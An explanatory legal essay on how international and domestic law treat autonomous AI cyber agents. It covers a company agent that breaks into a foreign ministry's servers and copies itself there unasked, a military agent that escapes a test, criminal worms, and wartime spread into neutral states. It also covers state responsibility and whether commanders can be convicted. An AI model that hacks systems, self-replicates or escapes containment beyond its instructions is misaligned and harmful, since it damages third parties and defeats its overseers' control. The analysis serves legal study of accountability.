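The ban on indiscriminate weapons applies only in an armed conflict, only to weapons and other means or methods of attack, and only when a state or another party to the conflict uses them. An agent can fall outside the ban and still do great damage.

| Situation | Armed conflict? | Weapon? | Act of a state or a party to the conflict? | Law that matters most |
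|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's general-purpose agent attacks systems unasked | No | No | No | Domestic law |
| A military agent escapes from a peacetime test | No | Probably | Yes | Sovereignty |
| A criminal group releases a worm | No, or an unrelated one | Possibly | No | Domestic criminal law |
| A wartime agent spreads into neutral states | Yes | Probably | Yes | The ban itself, and neutrality law |

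### An agent that attacks without being told to

Suppose a company's AI agent is collecting statistics from public websites. When a foreign health ministry's site blocks it, the agent breaks in, copies itself to several of the ministry's servers and overloads them, all without being told to.

The ban applies only in armed conflict. Even in wartime, it probably would not cover an agent that nobody used, designed or intended to cause injury or damage, because such an agent is not a weapon under the Tallinn Manual's definition. For the same reason, it probably would not cover an army's supply-planning agent that disables an enemy hospital's computers without being instructed to, even though the army is a party to the conflict.

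The rules on attacks might still cover the supply-planning agent. In *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026) ask whether harm that an AI system initiates can be an "attack" even though nobody performed it deliberately. But according to CCDCOE, the argument that an attack requires a purpose to cause harm has not found wide support.

The army also cannot rely on its lack of intent once it has seen the agent disable a hospital. If it then connects the agent to enemy networks again, it is knowingly using software that causes damage. The agent would then probably be a weapon under the Tallinn definition, though lawyers who look only at its design would not count it as one.

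In peacetime, a state is not normally responsible for a private company's software, but it is responsible for its own agencies. AISI is a British government body, so what its test agents did to real people and organisations in July 2026 was probably attributable to Britain, although nobody had ordered it. AISI found no resulting harm, so few governments would call it a breach of international law.

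The company in the example would face domestic law. The basic hacking offences in Britain and the United States require a person to have acted intentionally, and here perhaps nobody did, so the ministry would probably have more success suing for negligence than asking for a prosecution. The main disagreement is over whether the developer, the customer or neither is at fault. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* argues that there is no legal vacuum, and predicts that organisations will need monitoring and audit records to show that they deployed their agents responsibly.

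### A military agent that escapes from a test

Suppose an army is testing an agent that destroys disks. A technician overlooks a network connection, and the agent escapes and ruins 400 computers at a foreign port.

This agent is a weapon under most definitions, and it belongs to a state, but the required armed conflict is absent. The prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court (ICC) accepts in its *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) that cyber attacks alone can start a conflict. But an accident is weak evidence that one state has used armed force against another. Buchan notes that states must review new weapons even in peacetime, but a state can carry out a proper review and still lose control of its agent.

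The most relevant rule is respect for other states' sovereignty. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, describes two ways to violate it. One is to cause serious enough effects on another state's territory. Having to replace 400 disks would qualify. The other is to interfere with a function that only governments perform, such as collecting taxes or holding elections. Such interference doesn't have to cause damage, so an agent that kept a tax office offline on the filing deadline could violate sovereignty even if every computer recovered.

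Britain does not accept that any such rule exists for cyber operations. Its attorney general said in 2018 that he could not derive a specific prohibition from the general principle of sovereignty. France, at the other extreme, treats any effect a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means as a breach. Most governments that accept the rule have not explained how much harm breaches it, and CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* finds no agreement on the threshold.

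All sides accept the separate rule against intervention, but it requires coercion. A state must try to force another state's decision on a matter that the other is free to decide, such as its trade policy. Schmitt gives the example of a state that uses ransomware against another country's only international port. This is intervention if the attackers want to force the country to ship its goods through their own logistics network, but not if they just want money. An army that lost control of its agent by accident was not trying to force any decision, so this rule probably does not help the port.

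Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), writing about automated cyber defences, claim that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all "depend on identifiable human intent". If so, the army would have violated nothing. Schmitt argues more convincingly that attribution depends on who ran the operation, and that a territorial breach of sovereignty depends on the operation's effects. Purpose matters mainly for intervention, where it helps to show coercion.

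The port's owners might also sue. The ICC prosecutor's draft cites a 2024 decision in a case against Bahrain, in which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that manipulating a computer in the United Kingdom from abroad is an act within the United Kingdom. That reasoning could make it harder for a foreign army to argue that it acted only at home.

### A criminal group's worm

A gang might release a worm that steals passwords and wipes the machines of anyone who resists. Shai-Hulud is the closest real example. The worm's code may be as destructive as any army's, but the gang is not a party to an armed conflict, and there may not even be one.

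A war elsewhere does not by itself change this. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor treats an act as a war crime only if the conflict played a substantial part in the offender's ability or decision to commit it, its purpose, or the way it was committed. The offender need not have wanted to help either side. A criminal acting only for attention or money could therefore meet this requirement by choosing victims because their country was at war, as the makers of CanisterWorm may have done with Iran.

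In most cases, police and prosecutors would rely on domestic criminal law. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has 81 parties according to Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes*, helps them obtain electronic evidence from abroad. States had signed a newer UN convention, but it was not yet in force in early 2026. The ICC's final policy leaves ordinary hacking and fraud to domestic law unless they form part of an international crime or facilitate one, according to CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes*.

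Crimes against humanity may be an exception, because they do not require a war. Under the prosecutor's draft, a hacker group could count as an "organisation" capable of committing them. The group would need a policy of attacking civilians on a large scale or systematically, for example by shutting down one hospital after another, knowing that patients would die. A worm built to steal passwords would clearly not qualify.

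If the gang's home country refuses to act, the victims' governments may invoke due diligence, the duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used to harm other states. HCSS (2025) lists this among the basic obligations of states that develop and use military AI. But a UN expert group presented it in 2015 as a voluntary norm for cyberspace, and governments still disagree about whether it is legally binding there. Even if it is, a government would probably not be in breach if it did not know about the worm or could not reasonably have stopped it.

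Attribution can also change as investigators learn more. A state is responsible for a gang's conduct if the gang acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. If North Korea was behind WannaCry, as the US and British governments say, releasing the worm was a state's act, and only the lack of a relevant armed conflict would keep it outside the ban.

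### A wartime agent that spreads into neutral states

The last situation has every element the ban requires, so the ban applies to the release. The dispute is over whether harm outside the warring states counts.

In CCDCOE's Scenario 28, malware aimed at an enemy command system may also ruin many civilian consoles in a neutral state. The scenario sets out two approaches to proportionality. One counts only harm in the enemy state, and its supporters worry that applying IHL to neutral countries would mean tolerating some civilian harm there. The other counts all foreseeable harm anywhere, and CCDCOE finds more support for it. This second approach fits the proportionality rule better, because the rule protects civilians without specifying where they must live.

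CCDCOE concludes that the harm is not excessive, even counting the neutral state's consoles, because the command system is so important to the enemy. But the attack probably violates neutrality law, because the damage in the neutral state is foreseeable and more than trivial.

Governments disagree about how much protection neutrality gives. According to CCDCOE's *Neutrality*, France, Switzerland and Romania say that warring states must not harm digital infrastructure in neutral countries, and Costa Rica also rules out operations that planners can reasonably expect to cause incidental harm there. Israel doubts that the rule protecting neutral territory applies in cyberspace. In 1995, the United States told the International Court of Justice in the nuclear weapons case that neutral states had never been entitled to escape all the effects of a war. The Tallinn experts would judge each case individually,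 and thought states would tolerate minimal effects.

In its nuclear weapons opinion, the court noted that some states think the principle of neutrality bans any weapon whose effects cannot be contained within the warring states. That reading would ban the release of most uncontrolled destructive worms, even without proof that they strike civilians and soldiers alike. The court did not adopt it, and the United States' objection to it would apply equally to worms.

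Austria says neutral countries must stop warring parties' cyber activities on their territory once they know or should know about them, although Switzerland points out that nobody can close the internet to one kind of traffic the way a country can close its airspace. If a neutral country fails to stop the activities, the injured side may claim a right to act against the infected computers itself, within the limits of the UN Charter. An agent that keeps attacking from a neutral country's servers could therefore draw that country into the war.

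Neutrality law covers only wars between states. If a government releases an agent against rebels and the agent damages computers in a neighbouring country, that country would have to rely on sovereignty instead.

### Is the state responsible after it loses control?

A state could not convincingly argue that an agent's actions were no longer its own because the agent had stopped responding to commands. The agent is a tool, not a separate legal actor. Schmitt explains that a military unit's autonomous operation is attributable to its state whether or not the unit could have anticipated the consequences. But what the unit could have anticipated may still affect whether the state broke a particular rule.

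The state's next defence would be *force majeure*, which excuses a breach that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made unavoidable. In *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, Albader (2023) considers whether it could excuse unintended damage by autonomous weapons. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which largely reflect customary law, a state cannot use the defence if it caused the situation or assumed the risk of it.

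A state that releases an agent it cannot recall has assumed that risk. It could hardly claim surprise, because the danger is well known. For example, Haataja warns in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that AI makes unpredictable or unintended effects more likely. The defence might work if an earthquake broke open a well-designed test facility and let the agent escape.

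Causation gives the state a better argument. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes two tests. The first is whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and the second is whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Harm from a copy seven generations removed from the original that has rewritten its own code may meet the first test but not the second. But requiring the state to have foreseen that copy's exact route would be too generous to the state. The link should be close enough if the state could foresee that copies would reach and damage civilian machines.

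### Can a court convict the commander?

Individuals are harder to hold responsible than states. Article 8(2)(b)(xx) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, makes it a war crime to use inherently indiscriminate weapons in a conflict between states, but only if the weapons are subject to a comprehensive prohibition and listed in an annex to the statute. States have not agreed on an annex, so the court cannot convict anyone under this provision. Self-propagating agents are not comprehensively prohibited, so adding them would take both a prohibition and an amendment to the statute.

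Prosecutors could instead charge an intentional attack on civilians. ICC judges have accepted that an indiscriminate attack may qualify, especially if the harm to civilians is so great that the attacker seems to have meant to target them. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's draft policy gives the intentional use of a "destructive, proliferating worm" as an example. The office issued the final policy on 3 December 2025, according to the American Society of International Law. CADE reports that the final policy also lists cyber activities with indiscriminate effects as an example.

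The crime of attacking civilians is complete when the attacker launches the attack, even if nobody is harmed. A commander who sent a destructive worm across the open internet could therefore be guilty even if defenders stopped it within minutes.

The prosecutor would still have to prove intent and knowledge. Wilmshurst and colleagues describe an operator who has little time to check an AI system's list of supposedly military networks. If the system then attacks a civilian network, the operator is unlikely to be guilty of attacking civilian objects, because they neither intended nor foresaw that result.

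At the ICC, a commander has the required knowledge of a consequence if they know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who has watched an agent escape into civilian networks in every test would probably meet this standard. Releasing an agent while only suspecting that it might escape is reckless, and recklessness is generally not enough at the ICC. But the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held in 2006 that recklessness is enough for the customary crime of attacking civilians, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. A national court applying the tribunal's standard might convict a commander whom the ICC would acquit.

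Command responsibility does not close the gap, because it makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that the superiors failed to prevent or punish. Software cannot commit a crime, so if no human subordinate had the necessary intent, there may be no crime for which the commander can be held liable.

Claims that the harm was unintended also need checking against the code. Wilmshurst and colleagues cite NotPetya, which reached more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries, as malware that may have spread further than its users wanted. But its makers left out a target check they could have built.

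States have said little about any of this. Wilmshurst and colleagues found that more than 100 states have a national or regional position on international law in cyberspace, and that only Austria's refers to international criminal law.

### Is the release itself the wrongful act?

The opposite claim is that a state does wrong as soon as it releases an agent it cannot control, whatever happens afterwards. In wartime, Article 51(4)(c) largely supports this. An attack is unlawful from the start if the attacker cannot limit its effects as required, and losing contact with the agent later cannot excuse it.

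The claim goes too far if it covers every uncontrollable agent. On a sealed military network, the same agent may be unable to harm civilians. In peacetime, no general rule prohibits releasing such an agent, and on most views a violation of sovereignty requires some effect on another country. If engineers stop the army's escaped disk-destroyer before it reaches a foreign computer, the army has been careless but probably has not violated another country's sovereignty.

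A state can lose control of an agent without having been wrong to release it. It may have tested the agent thoroughly and built in an off switch that failed for a reason nobody could have foreseen. The usual standard under the rules on targeting is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states strictly liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons, so that victims could be compensated without proof of fault. States have not adopted the proposal.

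Reasonableness is hard to judge when software changes itself. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, warns that limited tests may leave commanders acting in good faith unsure whether they can rely on an AI tool. It nevertheless concludes that AI creates no difference in kind that would stop existing law from applying. If tests cannot show where an agent will stop, a reasonable commander would keep it off any network with a route to civilian systems.

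That standard works better against states than against individuals. The ICC requires knowledge for a conviction, so a commander who avoids testing may be harder to convict than one who orders tests and reads the results. States could reduce this incentive to avoid testing by requiring officers to sign off on the test results before they authorise a release.
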